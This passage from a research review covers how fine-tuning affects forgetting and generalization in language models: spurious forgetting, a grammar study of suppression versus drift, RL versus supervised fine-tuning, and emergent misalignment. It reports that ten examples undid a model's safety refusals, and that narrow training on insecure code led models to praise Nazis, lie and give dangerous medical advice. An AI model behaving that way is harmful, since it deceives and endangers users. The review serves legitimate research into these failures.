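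This is strong evidence that the facts had survived. Questions about one invented person don't reveal another's birthday, so the retraining could have restored only the model's way of answering. The scoring also understates the recovery, because the 10% figure counts an answer as correct if its first token is right, while the recovered answers had to match exactly.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They found that the first 150 steps changed the weights largely in the same directions as the earlier question training, and they conclude that those steps undid that training. They also report that a safety-trained model stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples and began refusing them again after training on ten others.

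Other researchers have also recovered abilities that seemed lost. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) did so in fine-tuned language models, and related work has brought back suppressed abilities with different prompts or found them in the models' activations.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The small drop to 96% suggests that longer training may cause real loss. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained for far longer, on data whose rules they had written.

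Their artificial grammar generates strings of 16 tokens. It starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for four levels. In the main version, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level. These six pairs are synonyms, or different ways to write the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each string has only one derivation.

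The full grammar has $24 \times 6^{15}$, or about 11 trillion, possible strings. The researchers trained small transformers on random samples of them for a million steps. For fine-tuning, they deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level, added no new rules, and continued training on strings from the reduced grammar for up to ten million more steps. The fine-tuning data was narrow but large, because the reduced grammar still has about 344 million strings and every batch was a fresh sample.

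Suppose a symbol A can become either "b c" or "d e", and the second rule is one of those deleted. The fine-tuned model should stop writing "d e" for A, but it could still recognize that "d e" in its input means A. Luo and colleagues measured these two abilities separately.

In the generation probe, the model writes 8,192 strings, and a program parses them with the original grammar to measure how often they use deleted rules. Before fine-tuning, they use deleted rules about half the time.

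The representation probe measures recognition. The researchers took a string $x$ from the reduced grammar and made a second version $Rx$ in which a deleted synonym replaced one of the kept pairs. They recorded the model's final activation just before the last token for each version, rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and variance, and computed

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right]$$

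where $\hat h$ is the rescaled activation and $d$ is its length. A score near 1 means that the model still treats the two pairs as equivalent. To find the score for inputs that differ in meaning, the researchers also replaced symbols with different symbols.

### Fast suppression, slow drift

Early in fine-tuning, deleted rules nearly vanished from the strings the model generated, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. The representation score stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps.

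The model also continued to use what it recognized. When the context contained deleted rules but only kept rules generated the last token, it predicted that token about as well as possible until the representation score began to fall. When the researchers gave it a first half of a string that contained deleted rules, it usually wrote a second half that fitted, using kept rules rather than deleted ones. Much later in training, its second halves often no longer fitted such first halves.

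Retraining on the full grammar gave a similar result, though the researchers report it for only one run. When retraining started in the long interval between suppression and drift, the model relearned the deleted rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network could learn them. When it started at the end of fine-tuning, this was true only of the top level. Relearning had already begun to slow while the representations were intact, because continued fine-tuning kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules, and retraining had to reverse this first.

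A falling representation score shows that the model encodes a deleted pair differently from its synonyms, but it doesn't prove that the information has disappeared. The study's linear probe has the same limitation because the researchers fitted it only on kept rules and then tested it on deleted ones. A probe trained on both might still identify the symbol. The stronger evidence of loss is that the model could no longer use the deleted rules in context and had lost most of its advantage in relearning them.

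### Steady pushes and random steps

Luo and colleagues say drift takes much longer because accumulated noise moves weights more slowly than a steady push does. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so every step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, regardless of how large the gradient is.

If the gradient for a weight keeps the same sign, all steps add up, and after $t$ steps the weight has moved by $\eta t$. If the gradient averages zero and only varies from batch to batch, each step is $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ at random. Write the $i$-th step as $\eta\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The products of different steps average to zero, which leaves

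$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}\eta\,\varepsilon_i\right)^2\right] = \eta^2 t$$

The typical distance is the square root of this, $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If a change in the model requires its weights to move a distance $D$, the two processes therefore need

$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} = \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

For a distance of 0.01, this gives the following numbers of steps:

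| Learning rate | Steady push | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In a real model, suppression and drift may require different distances, but each should still depend on the learning rate as the account predicts. Fine-tuning at 0.00003 instead of 0.0001 should make suppression take about 3.3 times as long and drift about 11 times as long. Luo and colleagues trained at these two rates and at 0.0003. They plotted the generation curves against $\eta t$ and the representation curves against $\eta^2 t$, and each set coincided across the three rates, as predicted.

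In a further experiment, the researchers removed the steady push against deleted rules by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose probability was already less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's. Use of the deleted rules then leveled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall. The representations still decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the damage.

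The researchers could also prevent the damage. At each step, they pulled the weights slightly back toward their original values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

With a strong enough pull $\lambda$ toward the starting weights $\theta_0$, the linear probe stayed accurate for the whole run, but the model still stopped writing deleted rules. Suppression evidently requires only a small change in the weights. Weight decay, which is common in fine-tuning, pulls the weights toward zero instead. It acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 for a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0001 and a decay $\lambda$ of 0.1. When this was shorter than the normal drift time, the model lost its representations sooner.

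The theory is less complete for the order in which the rules disappear. With $k$ rules kept per symbol, the time to suppress level $\ell$ grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$. For three kept rules, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, so the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues derive this from the size of the first gradient step, which depends on how much the deletion changes the probability of the next token. The step size is proportional to $1/k^{\ell/2}$ when few of the rules remain. But the derivation assumes fixed features and is justified only for the lowest level. A linear approximation of the network suppressed the higher levels more slowly than the real network did, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question.

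These results cover only training on data that is narrower than the original training data but consistent with it. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model had to relearn that level and those above it, but they analyzed this case in less detail.

### French, Turkish and Python

To test the account on natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on web documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone.

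The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French changed later. The researchers tracked these by comparing the activations for a French sentence with those for the same words in shuffled order. A model that still processes French should distinguish the two, and this one did until about step 100. Up to that point, a coherent French context also helped it predict the English sentence that followed. Afterward, it predicted that sentence about as well when the context was unrelated French sentences.

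To distinguish suppression from loss, the researchers retrained the model on both languages from different checkpoints. From the checkpoint at step 100, French recovered almost immediately. From checkpoints at step 1,000 and later, recovery took almost as long as learning French did for a model that had never seen it. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned on French alone, replaced French with Turkish, or removed weight decay.

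Both stages therefore occur in ordinary text, but they were much closer together than in the grammar. A thousand steps is about 33 million tokens, which is a lot for a small curated dataset, but larger fine-tuning runs can easily reach it. The timing probably depends on the model, the learning rate and the ability, so step 100 isn't a general threshold.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on more than 800,000 Python files. The files all used the same indentation in one experiment and the same style for inserting values into text in another. The researchers report similar timescales only "in limited cases". The evidence for two separate stages is therefore strong in small models trained from scratch but weak in larger pretrained ones, and none of these experiments used a small dataset.

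### Which layers change most?

Fine-tuning usually changes activations most near the output. Merchant and colleagues found this in all three of their BERT models, though how many layers changed depended on the task. The question-answering model resembled the original through layer 7, while the parser began to differ at layer 4 or 5. The changes were also larger on text like the training data than on Wikipedia sentences. Chopra compared activations in a newer language model and also found the largest change in the late layers.

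Davari and colleagues' image classifier shows why a large change need not mean lost information. For four of its six blocks, the table gives the accuracy of a new probe before and after training on the second set of classes. It also gives centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores from an earlier study that used the same network and procedure. CKA measures similarity and equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs alike.

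| Block | Probe before | Probe after | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| Third | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| Fifth | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| Last | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

In the fifth block, CKA fell to 0.31, but the probe's accuracy dropped by only one percentage point. Fine-tuning had rearranged the block's features but kept nearly all the information the old task required.

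Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, emphasize the bottom layers. When they froze these layers during later training, accuracy on old tasks was 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary training and at most 22% for the other methods they tried that used no stored data. The two findings are compatible because the layer where the activations change most need not be the one where the change begins. Each layer builds on the output of those below it, so a small change at the bottom can grow on its way up. Zheng and colleagues observed shifts that began in the bottom layers and spread to the top.

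Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, instead reports a collapse in the middle layers of ten recent open models. The figures are hard to rely on because the paper describes the learning rate as both constant and decaying. It also describes fine-tuning ten closed commercial models, but its account of the experiments doesn't explain how an outside researcher could do so.

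### Learning from the model's own outputs

Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, they usually come from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call training on the model's current outputs "on-policy" training.

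Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, then compared versions that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. In supervised runs on the science questions, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters also lost some of their older abilities as they improved on the new task.

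The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer in one wording 60% of the time, a correct answer in another wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. Both methods raise accuracy to 99%, but in different ways:

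| | Original | Reinforcement learning | SFT on the rarer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct wording | 60% | 84.9% | 1% |
| Rarer correct wording | 10% | 14.1% | 98% |
| Wrong answer | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| KL from original | 0 | 0.78 | 3.25 |

Reinforcement learning makes the correct answers a model already gives more likely, while keeping their proportions relative to one another the same. Supervised fine-tuning also shifts the model's wording toward that of its training targets.

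This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, the size of the change in weights or activations explained only 34% to 58%. That fits the early stage of the grammar experiments, when outputs changed a great deal while the weights moved only slightly.

Reinforcement learning protects older abilities only by keeping the model close to its original behavior. In the small network, the researchers could calculate which correct answers were closest to that behavior, and supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a separate comparison, learning from wrong answers made little difference. A model trained only on its own current correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning, while a model trained with a method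 that used wrong answers from another model forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on their own correct answers, collected once before training. This caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain on the new task. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially. A lower learning rate also reduced it, but the model then learned the new task less well.

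The failure with answers from the original model is surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct answers from a model's own distribution gives the closest distribution to it that is always correct, so fine-tuning on such answers should move the model very little. The failure may occur because the result applies to the full distribution, while a real dataset contains only a few answers per prompt. Repeated training on those answers can teach the model their exact wording, as in the experiments on verbatim memorization. Fresh answers would make memorization harder because their wording changes on each pass.

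Shenfeld and colleagues also compared activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a version of CKA that considers only each paragraph's nearest neighbors. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, even though the training had nothing to do with those paragraphs. This counts against the idea that supervised fine-tuning changes only the outputs. But a layer can have a low similarity score and still lose almost no information, as the image classifier's fifth block shows. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test whether brief retraining would restore the lost benchmark scores.

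Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without one. It shows a copy of the model an example solution, then uses that copy as a teacher for the model's own attempts. The paper reports better performance on new tasks and substantially less forgetting than with supervised fine-tuning.

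Later results disagree about how well self-distillation preserves old abilities. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a related method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after training on a coding benchmark. But in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the same method forgot more than GRPO in continual training and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this partly to the teacher and student reinforcing each other's errors. On-policy data is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the teacher is unstable.

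### How much can a small dataset erase?

A short fine-tuning run is likely to change how a model uses its representations more than the representations themselves. Zheng and colleagues' model stopped giving most of its old answers within 150 steps but still had the facts, and Luo and colleagues' model stopped writing French before its representations of French changed. Fine-tuning on 200 apologies for three epochs with a batch size of 16 takes about 38 steps, so a model that ends up apologizing to everyone may still be able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one internally.

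Narrow training can teach a shortcut without removing the knowledge that a better rule would use, which makes it less plausible that models fall back on rote recall because that knowledge was erased. A few steps of further training can restore old behavior, wanted or unwanted, so the shortcut may be easy to reverse.

The effects of training on a small dataset for a long time are less clear. Once a model fits every example, its gradients become small, but Adam rescales them, so the weights may continue to drift. But the random part of each step depends on differences between batches, which may be smaller when the examples are few and similar. Luo and colleagues always used fresh strings, so their experiments don't test this. To test it directly, one could train models on 200 strings, 20,000 strings and fresh strings from the same reduced grammar for the same number of steps, and compare when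 their representations begin to decay.

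## When does supervised fine-tuning generalize after all?

A model can keep its older abilities and still fail to apply what it has just learned to new cases. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this failure is typical of supervised fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning avoids it. Later studies reproduced the failure but found that it depends heavily on the training data, the length of training and the original model.

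In these comparisons, reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, so a program can score the model's attempts.

### Changing the rules of a card game

In Chu and colleagues' card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card exactly once. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Suppose the hand is a jack, a 6 and two 4s. Under the training rule, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 is a solution. Under the test rule, the same sum is 25, so the model needs another formula, such as (11 − 6) × 4 + 4.

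The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northwest" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. These are the success rates under the changed rules, counted per step for navigation:

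| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in the visual input had similar effects. After the model was trained on routes in New York, its success rate in other cities rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

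In the card game, the harm from SFT is clearer than the benefit of reinforcement learning. That benefit also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round.

Reinforcement learning needed some SFT beforehand. Without it, the original model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker could not score, and no run improved. But after too much SFT, the model applied the training rule to everything, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

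### A prompt that never changes

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the failure to generalize to the prompt. In the card game, the cards changed between training examples but the sentence about jacks, queens and kings stayed the same, so a model could fit every answer while ignoring that sentence.

They tested this idea on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of new puzzles. When the prompt renamed the commands, for instance to the numbers 1 to 4, the model solved none.

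To test whether the model could no longer solve the puzzle or was only using the wrong words, the researchers built a fake version of the game in which the prompt gave the new commands but only the old ones worked. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still work out the right moves but was not following the instructions. A Llama model behaved the same way in both games. The Qwen model was the exception in the card game, scoring only 1% in the fake version.

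The researchers then replaced the four command names in every training example with random words and explained them in the prompt. They also tried adding worked reasoning before each answer. The table shows the Qwen model's results in Sokoban. The hardest puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes, while all the training puzzles had one box.

| Training | Original commands | Commands renamed to numbers | Hardest puzzles | Fake version |
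|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| Varied prompts and worked reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instructions, but they did not help with harder puzzles. Similarly, in the card game, varying the rule in training raised the Qwen model's success from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5, but only from 7% to 9% when they counted as 12, a value it had never had to calculate with. Adding worked reasoning raised success with 12 to 90%.

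This evidence concerns how uniform the prompts are, not how large the dataset is. Lin and colleagues used about 4,000 Sokoban examples and 10,000 card hands drawn from the 800,000 in the original data. Varying the prompts has the same effect as the contrasting example in the two-weight model described earlier. Once the instruction changes along with the answer, a model can no longer fit the data without using the instruction.

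The comparison with reinforcement learning is less secure. The worked reasoning came from a model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on the same task, so the experiment does not show that SFT can do without it. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak in places. The Llama version solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, although it beat every kind of SFT on five-card hands in the card game.

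### Matching the number of answers

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several answers to each problem, while an SFT dataset often contains only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the difference in generalization this explains in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and common sense. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, or about 138,000 in all.

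For SFT, they took answers from either a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or the version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Answers | Average on the 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, stronger model's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained and 30% stronger model | About 15,000 | 40.1 |
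| SFT, stronger model's answers | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained and 10% stronger model | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT therefore matched reinforcement learning when it had as many answers, but only if most of them came from the RL-trained model. The best mixture's lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that it was better, given standard errors of about 0.4 on each score and a single training run per method. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gave similar results.

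Part of the gap probably comes from scoring rather than reasoning. The model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in many of the responses. This test and a variant of it account for 6.3 of the 8.9 points by which the fine-tuned model trailed the one trained with reinforcement learning.

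The set of problems stayed nearly the same throughout, so these results concern the number and variety of answers. They don't show what would happen with more problems or more varied ones.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that more answers to the same problems help with other subjects because larger sets include more of the rarely used ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each answer, which produced a list of 138, including factoring, proof by contradiction and working through cases. A few methods were very common and most were rare. As the number of answers per problem rose from one to eight, more of the rare methods appeared at least 100 times in the data, and the trained models used those methods more often on the other benchmarks.

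The first of these findings is partly automatic, because eight times as many answers will push more methods past a fixed threshold of 100. In a more informative experiment, the researchers compared a model trained only on answers that used the common methods with one trained on the full range. On MMLU-Pro, the restricted model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct answers, while the other model used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers. Training on rare methods therefore made the model better at using them, but these counts don't show how much of the difference in overall scores comes from this improvement.

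The researchers also prove a result for a one-layer model. In their setting, each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer depends on a different clue in the prompt. New prompts contain only one clue. For large $K$, the model after SFT handles clues whose answers make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training data for that question, but it succeeds at most half the time on clues whose answers make up $1/K$ or less. For 100 answers, these shares would be about 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, and the model learns all of them.

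That last result depends on an idealized model that starts with no preference among the clues and is trained by directly raising the total probability of all correct answers. In practice, reinforcement learning can strengthen a method only if the model happens to try it.

Reinforcement learning may also benefit from ignoring some of the problems. In GRPO, the algorithm used in these experiments, each attempt $i$ has a reward $r_i$, and the size and direction of its push on the model depend on

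$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) explains part of the gap in this way for models that process both images and text, and proposes filtering SFT data as a remedy. One of Hou and colleagues' results fits this account. When they dropped the problems that reinforcement learning had never solved, the SFT set shrank from about 15,000 examples to 10,000, yet performance outside mathematics improved.

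### Longer training, better solutions, stronger models

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied three other conditions. Their main dataset had about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and they kept only solutions with correct final answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can look as if it does not generalize when training stops too early. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had improved little in other areas and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its scores on programming, science and instruction following often fell at first, then recovered and ended above those of the original model. Response length rose sharply and then declined, and the longest responses tended to coincide with the worst scores.

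They also trained the same model on four different datasets of about 20,000 examples each, so the differences below don't come from size:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same problems, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
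| Same problems, human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Number game, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The topic is extremely narrow, and the examples contain no science or programming. But their worked reasoning includes trying a combination, noticing that it fails and going back, which is useful in other tasks. This is strong evidence against the claim that training on similar examples necessarily leads to rote recall. The human-written mathematics solutions covered a far wider range of problems, yet they made the model worse at almost everything.

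Results also depended on the original model. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the long mathematical reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model barely improved or got worse on every benchmark. The smallest model also kept writing very long responses, which suggests that it had learned the style of the reasoning without the substance.

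SFT did better than reinforcement learning on all five reasoning benchmarks in a comparison that used the same problems and number of updates for both. But SFT had the advantage of learning from a larger model's reasoning, and the two methods did not use equal computation.

### When test accuracy hides other damage

Fine-tuning may make a model worse even when its accuracy on new problems holds up. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, tracked accuracy and perplexity during fine-tuning. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 on a set of reference solutions means the model gives their tokens a typical probability of 1 in 16.

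As training went on, perplexity on unseen problems rose steeply while accuracy stayed level, a combination the researchers call over-memorization. This can happen because most problems have several valid solutions. SFT raises the probability of the solution in the training data and lowers that of all the alternatives, so the model puts most of its probability on one route. On an unseen problem, that route may still lead to the right answer, even if the model gives the reference solution a low probability.

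High perplexity is therefore not harmful in itself, but other problems came with it. The researchers compared two checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 100,000 mathematics examples, that did almost equally well on a standard test of school mathematics:

| Measure | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Same test with a harmless sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
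| Average accuracy on six less similar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Telling training examples from unseen ones (50 is chance) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

The later checkpoint also gave less varied answers, so trying several times helped it less. The drops in accuracy are small, and about half of the drop on less similar tests comes from one multiple-choice test on which both checkpoints scored below chance. The changes are clearer in confidence and in how easily an outsider could identify training examples.

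The effect appeared with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, and higher learning rates or more passes over the data brought it on sooner. Averaging the weights of the two checkpoints gave better accuracy than either checkpoint alone, with 78.5% on the standard test and 61.4% on the less similar tests. Another remedy multiplies each token's loss by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token, so that tokens the model already predicts well have less influence on training.

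Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues found that their models complied with more harmful requests after training on long mathematical reasoning, but the increase was much smaller after training on the final solutions alone.

### Do very small sets teach or elicit?

Some very small datasets have worked well, which seems to contradict the claim that few examples lead to recall. LIMA is a small instruction-following dataset, and Chu and colleagues cite it as evidence that SFT can act as a "format teacher". LIMO has 817 examples of long reasoning and s1 has 1,000, and Hou and colleagues list both among the studies that obtained strong reasoning from small, carefully chosen sets.

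These successes could mean that a few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to reason. Or the model may have already been able to reason, and the examples only showed it when to reason at length and how to present the answer. In that case, the content of the examples should matter little, and the same examples should help little if a model can't already reason.

The Countdown experiment tests both predictions, though with 20,000 examples. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-14B's score in competition mathematics from 14.7% to 41.7%, and the game can't have taught it the algebra or geometry that such problems require. The same examples raised the score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was weaker at reasoning, only from 1.7% to 2.3%. These results favor the explanation that training elicited skills Qwen3-14B already had.

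InternLM did improve when it was trained on mathematics with long reasoning, reaching 16.7% on competition mathematics and rising from 53.7% to 80.3% on an easier test. The content of the examples mattered a lot for this model, so it may have learned something new from them. Whether a dataset teaches a model something new or elicits what it already knows can therefore depend on the model as much as on the data.

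The difficulty of starting reinforcement learning without SFT also suggests elicitation. Lin and colleagues found that their original models earned almost no reward in either game, but ten steps of SFT, about 1,280 examples, were enough for reinforcement learning to work.

None of this is decisive, because a stronger model might also learn a new procedure faster. A more direct test is to sample many answers from the model before fine-tuning. If some of them already solve the problems, fine-tuning has made an existing ability more reliable. Researchers have applied this test to reinforcement learning and still disagree. According to Hou and colleagues, one study concludes that reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while another reaches the opposite conclusion by also checking the intermediate steps.

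If small fine-tuning sets mostly elicit abilities the model already has, their success is consistent with the two-weight model, in which training on a single example could preserve a rule from pretraining but could not create a new one. Fine-tuning can still add knowledge that is certainly new to the model, such as facts about invented people.

### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

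No study contradicts Lin and colleagues' finding that instructions have to vary in training if the model is to follow new ones. Researchers also widely agree that training on worked reasoning helps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), cites several studies in which models trained without it generalized poorly. The survey reports less agreement on how long the reasoning should be. One study found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, contrary to a common view that longer is better. That length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models.

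The studies conflict on whether to train on solutions written by a stronger model. This worked well for Ren and colleagues but poorly for Hou and colleagues, who trained a smaller model for a single pass over the data. Their model may have been in the early drop in performance that longer training reverses.

Studies also disagree about whether training on wrong answers helps. Hou and colleagues improved their results by adding about 98,600 answers with incorrect conclusions, while Ren and colleagues found that poor solutions did broad damage. But the wrong answers came largely from a version of the model being trained and probably contained many correct steps, whereas the poor solutions were short, human-written and often incomplete. The correctness of an answer's conclusion may matter less than how closely the answer resembles the model's own way of working.

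Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four passes over the data, but Ren and colleagues needed about eight for the full benefit. Long reasoning takes longer to learn, which may explain the difference. In both studies, combining high learning rates with many passes did harm.

The findings conflict most sharply over repetition. Hou and colleagues kept computation roughly fixed and found that several passes over fewer answers did worse than one pass over all of them. Ren and colleagues found the reverse. Eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 61.7% in competition mathematics and 59.9% in science, compared with 48.0% and 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000 scored higher still, at 66.0% and 63.3%, but took eight times as much computation. Both results would make sense if a model has to see each example often enough to learn it, and benefits from new examples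 after that. It might need only one pass over answers close to its own, but several over long reasoning from a larger model.

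## Why do some narrow datasets change a model's behavior everywhere?

Fine-tuning on a single kind of example sometimes changes how a model answers questions on subjects that don't appear in the examples. These cases are the strongest evidence that narrow training can produce more than recall, though a crude change applied to every input could affect the model's answers as widely as learning a general concept would.

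### Insecure code and old bird names

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then misbehaved on topics unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

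According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code that users requested for educational purposes. Since the educational examples contained the same kind of code, the apparent intent behind an answer seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Other narrow datasets have larger effects. Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

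Harmless data can have a related effect, which Betley and colleagues call weird generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon. The model adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. The bird-name dataset is small as well as narrow, while the insecure-code dataset is narrow but fairly large.

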